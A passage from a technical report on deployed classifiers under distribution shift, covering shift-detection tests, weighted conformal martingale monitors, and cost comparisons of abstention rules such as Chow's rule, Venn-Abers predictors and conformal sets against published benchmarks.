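The methods that always answer failed in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the last split in their training data, so their intervals stayed the same while the true values moved away. On the heating data, several covered only 2–4% of cases. Gaussian processes widened their intervals, in one case to twice the full range of the outcome, which gave 100% coverage but no useful information. Ensembles of neural networks assigned wider intervals to cases with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals were still too narrow, covering only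 60% of cases. A threshold on interval width could therefore trigger abstention usefully for the ensembles but not for the trees.

The aircraft engine data also exposed a mistake that no shift diagnostic would reveal. Each engine contributes many rows, one per flight cycle, so when the researchers chose calibration rows at random, rows from the same engine ended up in both the training and calibration sets. Those calibration rows are easier to predict than rows from a new engine, so the threshold came out too low. Even without shift, standard split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. The intervals also became narrower, so they looked more precise. Keeping all of each engine's rows in the same set prevented this.

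### Two-sample tests on recent inputs

Two-sample tests check whether a batch of recent inputs could plausibly have come from the source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can do this by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's scores, which give the share of cases at or below each score. In the three-group example that gap is 50 percentage points, because A shrinks from 70% to 20% of inputs. With 100 scores from each site, a gap of about 19 points is enough to reject at the 5% level.

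Tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy, introduced in the section on estimating weights, compare the model's internal features instead. They can detect changes that leave the distribution of scores the same. To set the threshold, the operator can repeatedly split source cases at random into two groups and record how large the discrepancy gets by chance.

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who tests 50 separate windows has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives this as a reason batch tests are poorly suited to continuous monitoring, since correcting for repeated tests reduces their power.

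Leong set the threshold for a sliding-window monitor by running it on 50 simulated streams without shift, recording the largest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of these maxima. The monitor then detected 86.8% of shifts while raising no alarm on a matching stream without shift. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 inputs on average. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. It also did not measure loss of accuracy.

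The simulated threshold's guarantee holds only for streams of the length and type used to set it. On mixed traffic, which is closer to what a deployed classifier receives, false alarms rose 5.4-fold until Leong recalibrated on representative data.

### Weighted conformal martingales

A sequential test can check every new case and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, built one from weighted conformal p-values:

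1. When a new case's label arrives, compute its nonconformity score.
2. Find the share of the total weight that belongs to cases with higher scores, counting a random fraction of any ties. This is the p-value.
3. Multiply an imaginary stake, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a limit such as 100.

A new input from B with label 0 has a score of 0.85. Only one of the usual 100 calibration cases scores higher, so the input's p-value falls between 0.3% and 6.2%, depending on the random fraction. If B's probability of class 1 had fallen to 0.60, such cases would make up 12% of inputs instead of 4.5%, and low p-values would become more common. Bets with ε = −1 would then make the stake grow. Each case can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 cases. In practice, the method divides the stake between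 the three bets and reallocates it using only past p-values.

If the weights are correct and the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The stake then does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A limit of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. Prinster and colleagues also give a version that restarts after each alarm and runs for at least c cases on average before a false alarm. They later found that their general theorem had omitted an assumption about how new cases depend on past ones, but the monitor for covariate shift satisfies it.

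A second martingale monitors only the inputs, using their distances to nearby source inputs, so it needs no labels. When it raises an alarm, the system starts estimating weights. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, conditional shift is the likely cause. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe for weighting. But a conditional shift combined with a covariate shift would also set off both, so the operator still has to examine the new labels.

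On three datasets with conditional shifts, the main martingale took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm. An earlier method, which tracks coverage failures directly, took 537, 603 and 803 cases at the same 1% limit on false alarms. When both kinds of monitor instead used a limit on the average time between false alarms, the advantage largely disappeared on two of the datasets (102 cases against 111, and 156 against 154).

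### What inputs cannot reveal

A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect a conditional shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, so detecting one requires labels. For example, if the probability of class 1 in B falls to 0.60 while the group shares stay the same, η, the weights, the test-point share, the distances and the ESS do not change.

In the benchmark's air-quality data, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the source data's range on any one feature, but colder weather and an ageing sensor changed how the readings related to the value being predicted. Monthly coverage of the Gaussian process intervals stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March. The weighted method achieved 95% coverage on the winter inputs it answered, although no theorem guaranteed that result.

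The size of the prediction set can be equally uninformative. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated five kidney-disease models on one dataset and tested them on hospital records from another. Coverage was between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%. The logistic regression model returned one label for every patient, so a system that abstains on two-label sets would have answered every case and been wrong in 76% of them. A check on the inputs might have caught this shift.

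Some monitors are designed to predict errors without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models that all fit the training data. These methods can separate harmful covariate shifts from harmless ones, but they cannot detect a purely conditional shift either, because the same inputs always produce the same estimated errors and the same disagreement.

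Covariate shift and conditional shift may often occur together. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on using language models to imitate survey respondents, cites a 2025 analysis of 680 studies in which conditional shift was usually no larger than covariate shift. The 2026 paper therefore treats poor overlap as an early warning of conditional shift. This is a good reason to collect labels when the inputs change, but it is weaker evidence that stable inputs are safe, because a new engine fault or a change of office-holder may not follow the pattern of those studies.

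### A test that uses a few target labels

If the weights are correct and the shift is purely a covariate shift, the weighted distribution of source scores should match the plain distribution of target scores. Pournaderi turns this into a weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With m calibration cases and n labelled target cases, the statistic is

T = √(mn/(m + n)) × (largest gap between the two cumulative distributions).

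The critical value depends on the weights and scores, so the operator estimates it with a bootstrap. The false-alarm rate is correct only in large samples.

A rejection means the weights are wrong, the distribution of labels given inputs has changed, or both, and the test does not distinguish between these cases. It also does not detect changes that cancel out in the scores. Suppose B consists of the two types B1 and B2 from the Venn-Abers section, which share a score. If the probability of class 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.65 in B1 and rises from 0.55 to 0.65 in B2, the target distribution of scores stays the same. Average set coverage is unaffected because it depends only on that distribution, but coverage in B1 drops by 30 points.

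When there are far fewer target labels than calibration cases, the number of target labels limits the test's power. A fall in B's probability of class 1 from 0.85 to 0.60 creates a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited calibration data, the classical 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of target labels, so it takes around 330 labels to detect a gap of that size. With 50 labels, the gap would have to be about 19 points to reach the critical value.

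An operator who cares about only one threshold can use 50 labels more effectively by counting misses, meaning true labels that fall outside the prediction sets. At the weighted threshold of 0.60, the expected miss rate is 4.9% if nothing is wrong and 12.4% if B has changed. An alarm set at six or more misses has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% and detects the change 60% of the time. These figures assume a calibration set large enough to predict the 4.9% accurately.

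For either test, the labelled cases should be a random sample of target inputs. In many systems, most labels come from cases the system declined, because people handle those. These labels do not show whether the answers the system does give are still correct.

### When a detected shift is harmless

Suppose the three-group system moves to a site where 90% of inputs come from A, 5% from B and 5% from C. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 300 inputs from each site would almost certainly detect the shift. Yet the expected loss of Chow's rule falls from 0.064 to 0.036, so stopping the system would give up most of the benefit of the easier cases.

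Prinster and colleagues found the same problem in medical spending data. After a covariate shift, coverage of the ordinary conformal intervals rose, but the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted version adapted to the new inputs, gave narrower intervals and raised no alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the model's average loss instead of its inputs, and raises an alarm only when that loss rises too far above normal.

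Declining individual inputs can also do more harm than good. Srivastava and Kassetty simulated a laboratory that can test 124 of 832 molecules and wants those with high lipophilicity. Choosing the molecules with the highest predicted values gave a success rate of 61.5%. The rate fell to 59.1% when they first removed the fifth of molecules with the widest intervals. Removing the most novel fifth instead gave 60.7%, which was not clearly different from 61.5%. Across 20 combinations of testing budget and abstention rate, filtering by interval width never significantly improved the success rate and significantly lowered it in 16. Filtering by novelty helped in three, all with small budgets.

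Labelling some of the new inputs is an alternative to declining them all. An early demonstration, *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. With 100 inputs chosen from the new data and labelled, its method raised the area under the curve of accuracy against answer rate from 79.4% with earlier methods to 88.8%.

### An order of checks

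The checks below are in order from preparation to live monitoring. "Proved" means that the stated limit on errors or false alarms has been proved, but only under the conditions given.

| Step | Check | Response | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does any patient, engine or site have rows in both the training and calibration sets? | Split the data again by unit | Needed for exchangeability |
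| 2 | Does each region have enough calibration cases? For a 10% error cap, 22 are enough if none is an error. | Decline the region or collect more cases | Proved at 90% confidence for one region fixed in advance, if the weights are constant within it |
| 3 | Is η above 0.9 anywhere? | Decline that region | Rule of thumb |
| 4 | Is the ESS below (1 − α)/α? | Delay the launch and collect more calibration data | Rule of thumb, based on an input of average weight |
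| 5 | Does a new input's test-point share exceed α? | Decline the input | Proved for known weights |
| 6 | Is the p-value for its distance from the source 1% or less? | Decline the input | Proved limit on false alarms for source inputs; the choice of 1% is a rule of thumb |
| 7 | Does a test on recent inputs or scores exceed its simulated threshold? | Label a random sample of recent inputs | Rule of thumb |
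| 8 | Has the weighted martingale's stake reached 100? | Decline the affected region, or stop the system if no region stands out | Proved 1% limit on false alarms if the weights are correct |
| 9 | After recalibration, does the weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reject on fresh target labels? | Keep the affected region or system offline | Proved for large samples only |

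## The methods compared on cost and answer rate

A system that passes these checks still needs a rule for when to answer. The comparison below uses the expected cost of each rule at the target site of the three-group example, where A, B and C make up 20%, 30% and 50% of inputs and have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40, respectively. It leaves out sampling error and assumes the importance weights are correct.

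Chow's rule answers wherever the error probability is below c, so it answers in more groups as abstention gets dearer:

- c = 0.05, answering in A: 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.044
- c = 0.2, answering in A and B: 0.004 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.149
- c = 0.45, answering everywhere: 0.004 + 0.045 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.249

Weighted conformal sets at α = 0.1 contain one label in A and B and two in C, whatever the value of c, so their cost is 0.049 + 0.5c. Unweighted sets contain one label everywhere and have a cost of 0.249. The answer rate is in brackets.

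| Rule | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.044 (20%) | 0.149 (50%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Venn-Abers, ample data | 0.044 (20%) | 0.149 (50%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Weighted conformal, α = 0.1 | 0.074 (50%) | 0.149 (50%) | 0.274 (50%) |
| Unweighted conformal, α = 0.1 | 0.249 (100%) | 0.249 (100%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Never answering | 0.050 (0%) | 0.200 (0%) | 0.450 (0%) |

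The weighted sets match the lowest-cost rule only when c is between 0.15 and 0.40. At c = 0.05, they have a higher cost than a system that never answers. At c = 0.45, they have a higher cost than the unweighted sets, even though the unweighted sets contain the true label only 75.1% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

The reason is that α contains no information about c. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies a cautious decision-maker who sees only the prediction set and picks the action with the best worst case. Answering has a worst-case loss of 0 when the set is {1} and of 1 when it is {0, 1}. A loss of 1 is worse than any abstention cost below 1, so this decision-maker answers on one label and abstains on two at every abstention cost in the table. The single-label rule suits someone who wants protection against a bad outcome with high probability,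 but it does not minimise average cost.

### Tuning α to a price

For c below 0.5, a conformal threshold of 1 − c reproduces Chow's rule (see the section on conformal sets). The matching α is the share of true labels that score above 1 − c. No set is empty at this threshold, so every set that leaves out the true label gives a wrong answer. The matching α therefore equals the share of all inputs that Chow's rule answers wrongly. In the example, a range of α values works for each c because each group has only one error probability.

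| Price c | α that matches on the source | α that matches on the target | Highest set coverage promised on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% to 4.4% | 0.4% to 4.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% to 8.4% | 4.9% to 24.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.45 | 8.4% to 14.4% | 24.9% to 54.9% | 75.1% |

The right α depends on the mix of inputs as well as on c. Suppose a designer with c = 0.45 tunes α to 10% on the source, where it gives the lowest cost. After the shift, correct weights restore 90% set coverage but raise the cost from 0.249 to 0.274, so keeping the old threshold of 0.40 would have been better. To get the lowest cost with the weights, the designer has to raise α to at least 24.9%, which reduces the guaranteed coverage to 75.1% or less.

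Without exact probabilities, a designer can estimate the weighted cost at each α from labelled source cases and choose the α with the lowest estimate. But according to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), the coverage guarantee no longer holds if α depends on the calibration data. The paper addresses this with a confidence band that holds for every α at once. If there is no shift, using the standard one-sided band at 90% confidence means subtracting 3.4 percentage points from the observed coverage with 1,000 calibration cases and 10.7 points with 100.

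The designer can avoid this subtraction by splitting the labels, picking α on one part and setting the threshold on the other. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) proves a related result for choosing among several conformal predictors, if the choice does not use the calibration data. Both guarantees concern set coverage, and the expected cost remains an estimate.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, one α is not enough. Let a false positive cost f and a missed positive cost m. Predicting class 1 is then cheaper than abstaining when the probability of class 0 is below c/f, and predicting class 0 is cheaper when the probability of class 1 is below c/m. These are separate cut-offs for the two labels. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that abstention disappears when two such cut-offs add up to 1, which happens here at

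c = f × m/(f + m).

With f = 1 and m = 10, no abstention that costs more than 0.91 is worth buying, however uncertain the input.

### What Venn-Abers adds

A Venn-Abers pair matches Chow's rule in the first table because, with enough data, p0 and p1 both approach the true probability in each group. This requires pure groups, in which all inputs have the same probability of class 1. Vovk and Petej note that in their original version, which retrains the model for each input, p0 and p1 can stay far apart even on very large datasets if the model is so flexible that its predictions can depend on only a few cases.

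With few data, the Venn-Abers rule abstains more often than a threshold on the observed share of positives. At c = 0.2, the two rules agree if the number of cases in a block is a multiple of five. At every other size, Venn-Abers requires exactly one more positive to answer. The rules then differ only when a group has the minimum number of positives that the threshold rule requires. On the target, abstaining in that case adds 0.015 to the loss if the group is B, which the system should answer, and subtracts 0.100 if the group is C.

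With 60 source cases, B has 12 and C has 6. Only the simple threshold answers in B if exactly 10 of the 12 are positive, and only it answers in C if exactly 5 of the 6 are. The expected saving on the target is

0.187 × 0.100 − 0.292 × 0.015 = 0.014.

The next table shows the same calculation for larger samples, assuming each group forms its own block. Group A is almost never on the borderline.

| Source cases | Borderline in B | Borderline in C | Change in cost on the source | Change in cost on the target |
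|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 29.2% | 18.7% | −0.001 | −0.014 |
| 120 | 20.9% | 6.4% | +0.001 | −0.003 |
| 240 | 11.4% | 1.0% | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The caution therefore helps on the target when the borderline count is at least 0.15 times as likely in C as in B. On the source, the count must be at least half as likely in C as in B, because C is rare there and mistakes in it matter less overall. At 240 cases, the caution does slightly more harm than good at both sites. It is most useful when the calibration set is small and the target has many inputs that were rare in that set.

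### An overconfident model

Now suppose the model reports a probability of 0.90 for class 1 in C, where the true probability is still 0.60, and reports the correct probabilities for A and B. It then ranks C as safer than B, whereas the overconfident model in the section on reject-option rules ranked the groups correctly.

Chow's rule now uses an estimated error probability of 0.10 in C. At c = 0.05 it still answers only in A, but at c = 0.2 it answers everything and has a cost of 0.249. At c = 0.12 it would even answer in C while abstaining in B.

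Label 0 in C now has a score of 0.90 instead of 0.60. Scores up to 0.85 account for only 79.6% of the target's true labels, so the weighted conformal threshold at α = 0.1 rises to 0.90. Inputs in B and C then get two labels each, so the system answers only in A, at a cost of 0.004 + 0.8c. The unweighted threshold falls to 0.15, and every input still gets one label.

Because C now has the higher score but the lower share of positives, isotonic regression merges it with B. Their weighted share of positives is

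(0.30 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.60)/0.80 = 0.69.

At c = 0.2, this value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the Venn-Abers rule abstains in both groups. At c = 0.45, it exceeds 0.55, so the system answers in both. A single confidence cut-off, chosen to minimise weighted cost on labelled source cases, leads to the same decisions.

| Rule | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule on reported probabilities | 0.044 (20%) | 0.249 (100%) | 0.249 (100%) |
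| Weighted Venn-Abers, ample data | 0.044 (20%) | 0.164 (20%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Cut-off tuned to weighted cost | 0.044 (20%) | 0.164 (20%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Weighted conformal, α = 0.1 | 0.044 (20%) | 0.164 (20%) | 0.364 (20%) |
| Unweighted conformal, α = 0.1 | 0.249 (100%) | 0.249 (100%) | 0.249 (100%) |
| Never answering | 0.050 (0%) | 0.200 (0%) | 0.450 (0%) |

At c = 0.2, labelled data thus protect against overconfidence with any of the three weighted methods. The drawback of the conformal sets is that, at c = 0.45, they abstain in two groups where the system should answer. Tuning α would fix this but needs care. At c = 0.2, raising α from 20% to 21% lowers the threshold to 0.85, and the system then answers in C and abstains in B, which gives a cost of 0.264.

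The weights also matter for Venn-Abers, though not at the three values of c in the table. Without them, the merged share of positives is 0.77. At c = 0.25, the unweighted rule would answer everywhere, at a cost of 0.249, while the weighted rule would answer only in A, at a cost of 0.204.

None of the rules achieves the 0.149 that was possible at c = 0.2, because ranking all the groups together by score puts C ahead of B. Calibrating each group separately or using a separate cut-off for each group would achieve it.

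*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared these two repairs on a real model, with the same costs of 1 for an error and c for an abstention. Answering everything cost 0.306 per item. Recalibrating within each group and using one cut-off reduced the cost by up to 0.028 compared with using one cut-off on the published confidences, with the largest reduction at c = 0.15. Keeping the published confidences and using a separate cut-off for each group also reduced it by up to 0.028. The recalibration preserved the order within each group, so the two repairs differ mainly in whether the operator maintains one cut-off or a table of them.

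### Published comparisons

No published study appears to compare reject-option thresholds, Venn-Abers predictors and weighted conformal sets together under covariate shift. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested Venn-Abers predictors without abstention or shift, and Heng and Soh left conformal methods out of their tests on shifted images because they aimed to design better confidence scores.

The most detailed recent comparison is in Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*. They checked synthetic passport photographs against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each requirement, a logistic model estimated the probability of a violation, and a rule then accepted the photograph, rejected it or asked for a retake. The results are averages over five splits of the data into training, calibration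 and test sets, with no person appearing in more than one set per split.

The last two columns below show the expected cost of those results when a retake costs 0.2. The first weights all errors equally, and the second uses a cost of 10 for a missed violation and 1 for a false alarm. Every photograph violates exactly one requirement, so violations make up one fourteenth of the decisions.

| Rule | Retakes | Error among answered | Violations accepted | Cost, equal errors | Cost, missed violation = 10 |
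|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Chow's rule, tuned to 10% retakes | 9.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| Two tuned thresholds | 7.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Conformal, one threshold | 7.4% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 0.051 | 0.082 |
| Conformal, one threshold per class | 10.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.060 | 0.085 |
| Randomised adaptive sets | 7.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.041 | 0.066 |

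Adaptive sets add labels in order of probability until their total reaches a target. All three conformal rules used α = 0.1, which was not tuned to any error costs. When both types of error cost the same, the first two rules cost more than never abstaining. The two-threshold rule, which was tuned using the 10-to-1 costs, has the lowest cost in both columns. However, in 27 of 70 fits no pair of thresholds met the retake target, so the researchers used a fixed band from 0.4 to 0.6.

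For the requirement that a photograph show no posterisation (too few colour tones), conformal sets with a separate threshold for each class contained the true label in 89% of violations, compared with 37% for sets with a single threshold, both averaged over ten splits. When violations are rare, a method can fail on most of them and still have a low total cost.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) scored 1,000 decisions on molecules of the rarer class, with 1 for a correct call, −5 for a wrong one and −0.5 for abstaining and sending the molecule to a laboratory. On this report's scale, c = 1.5/6 = 0.25. A classifier that always answered scored −1,496, single-threshold conformal sets −1,337 and per-class sets +220. Sending every molecule to the laboratory would have scored −500, which is better than the single-threshold sets. The score ignores errors on the common class,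 so it cannot show which method has the lowest cost overall.

A larger cost benchmark shows a bigger advantage for conformal sets than its design justifies. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) used 15 tabular datasets, seven kinds of classifier and ten random seeds. A false alarm cost 1 and a missed positive cost 10. When a review cost 0.5, the paper's per-class conformal method cost 0.313 per case, against 0.510 for a cost-adjusted threshold, a saving of 38.6%.

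That threshold never abstains, so its cost should not depend on the cost of review, yet the paper's main results table lists it as 0.340. The saving would be about 8% relative to that figure. The same table lists a cost of 0.021 for the conformal method with 71.9% of cases sent to review, which is possible only if review costs almost nothing. The benchmark omits Chow's rule with the correct two cut-offs. It includes a rule that abstains at low confidence, but that rule uses the same cut-off for both classes despite their unequal error costs.

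The benchmark also reports that review remains worthwhile at costs up to 4.35 when a missed positive costs 50, but this shows only that the baseline threshold was performing badly. Predicting class 1 never costs more than 1, the cost of a false alarm, so no sensible rule would send a case to review at a cost of 4.35.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) assigns a cost of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a deferral and 5 to an error, which corresponds to c = 0.2. Thresholds tuned on calibration data lowered the cost of all four trained classifiers. In seven tests with prompted language models, Chow's fixed threshold deferred every ticket, at a cost of 1 per ticket, because the models' confidence was too low or did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic calibration corrected the average level of the probabilities but did not consistently improve their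 ranking.

There is less evidence under shift. In its 1,024 simulated settings, *Certify or Refuse* also tested whether weighted conformal sets could meet both a cap on selective risk and a minimum answer rate, although the sets guarantee neither. The sets led to a claim of success in 40 settings, and in all 40 they violated the joint requirement significantly more often than allowed.

When the questions shifted from Wikipedia to news, no rule based on the tested confidence scores could have met the requirement of answering 60% of questions with at most 10% errors. A check against the true labels showed that, at that error level, Llama-3-8B, an old model, could answer at most about 5% of questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at most 21%.

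Srivastava and Kassetty kept the model and test molecules fixed and changed only the calibration data. For lipophilicity, 90% intervals contained the true value 84.1% of the time when the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data, and 90.4% when they had new structures, like the test molecules. The system declined the same molecules in both cases because conformal calibration widened every interval by the same amount, which kept the intervals in the same order of width. Their weighted version also kept the order because it used one weight for all test molecules. The exact weighted method could change the order because it gives each input its own threshold.

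*Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022) is the closest precedent for comparing the Venn and conformal families on shifted data. It used Venn predictors, though not Venn-Abers, to decide which cases to answer. On its shifted test data, the system answered 5% to 78% of cases, with 94% to 99% accuracy. In the test with the fewest answers, only 75% of one version's few answers for one class were right. These results predate current models and do not include a penalty for abstaining.

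### Choosing a method

The table below includes two methods for operators who have a cap on errors instead of a price. All five methods assume that the distribution of labels given inputs is the same at both sites, so any of them can fail under conditional shift. Learn-then-test can also be unreliable when very few cases are answered, and *Learn then Test* (2021) excludes thresholds that leave fewer than 25 answered cases in its ImageNet experiment.

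| Method | Guarantee | Inputs needed | Main failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Lowest expected cost on any mix of inputs, if the error probabilities are exact | A price c and a probability for each input | Overconfidence in groups that were rare on the source | The price is known and target labels have confirmed the probabilities |
| Weighted Venn-Abers | One of the two probabilities is calibrated on the target, averaged over calibration sets | A score for two classes, labelled source cases and known weights | One score covers inputs that need different decisions | The price varies between inputs, or calibration data are scarce |
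| Weighted conformal sets | Average set coverage of at least 1 − α on the target | A score, labelled source cases, known weights and α | α does not reflect the price, and errors can concentrate among the answers | A person will use sets with several labels |
| Learn-then-test | Selective risk below a cap for all but a share δ of calibration sets | A cap, an ordered list of thresholds, labelled cases and, under shift, known weights | It certifies nothing when labels are few or the risk is close to the cap | The operator needs a fixed threshold for inputs that arrive one at a time |
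| Weighted conformal selection or SCoRE | A cap on the expected share of wrong answers in a batch, with batches without answers counted as zero | A batch of inputs, labelled source cases and known weights | A poor risk score leads to very few answers | Each answer triggers spending or action |
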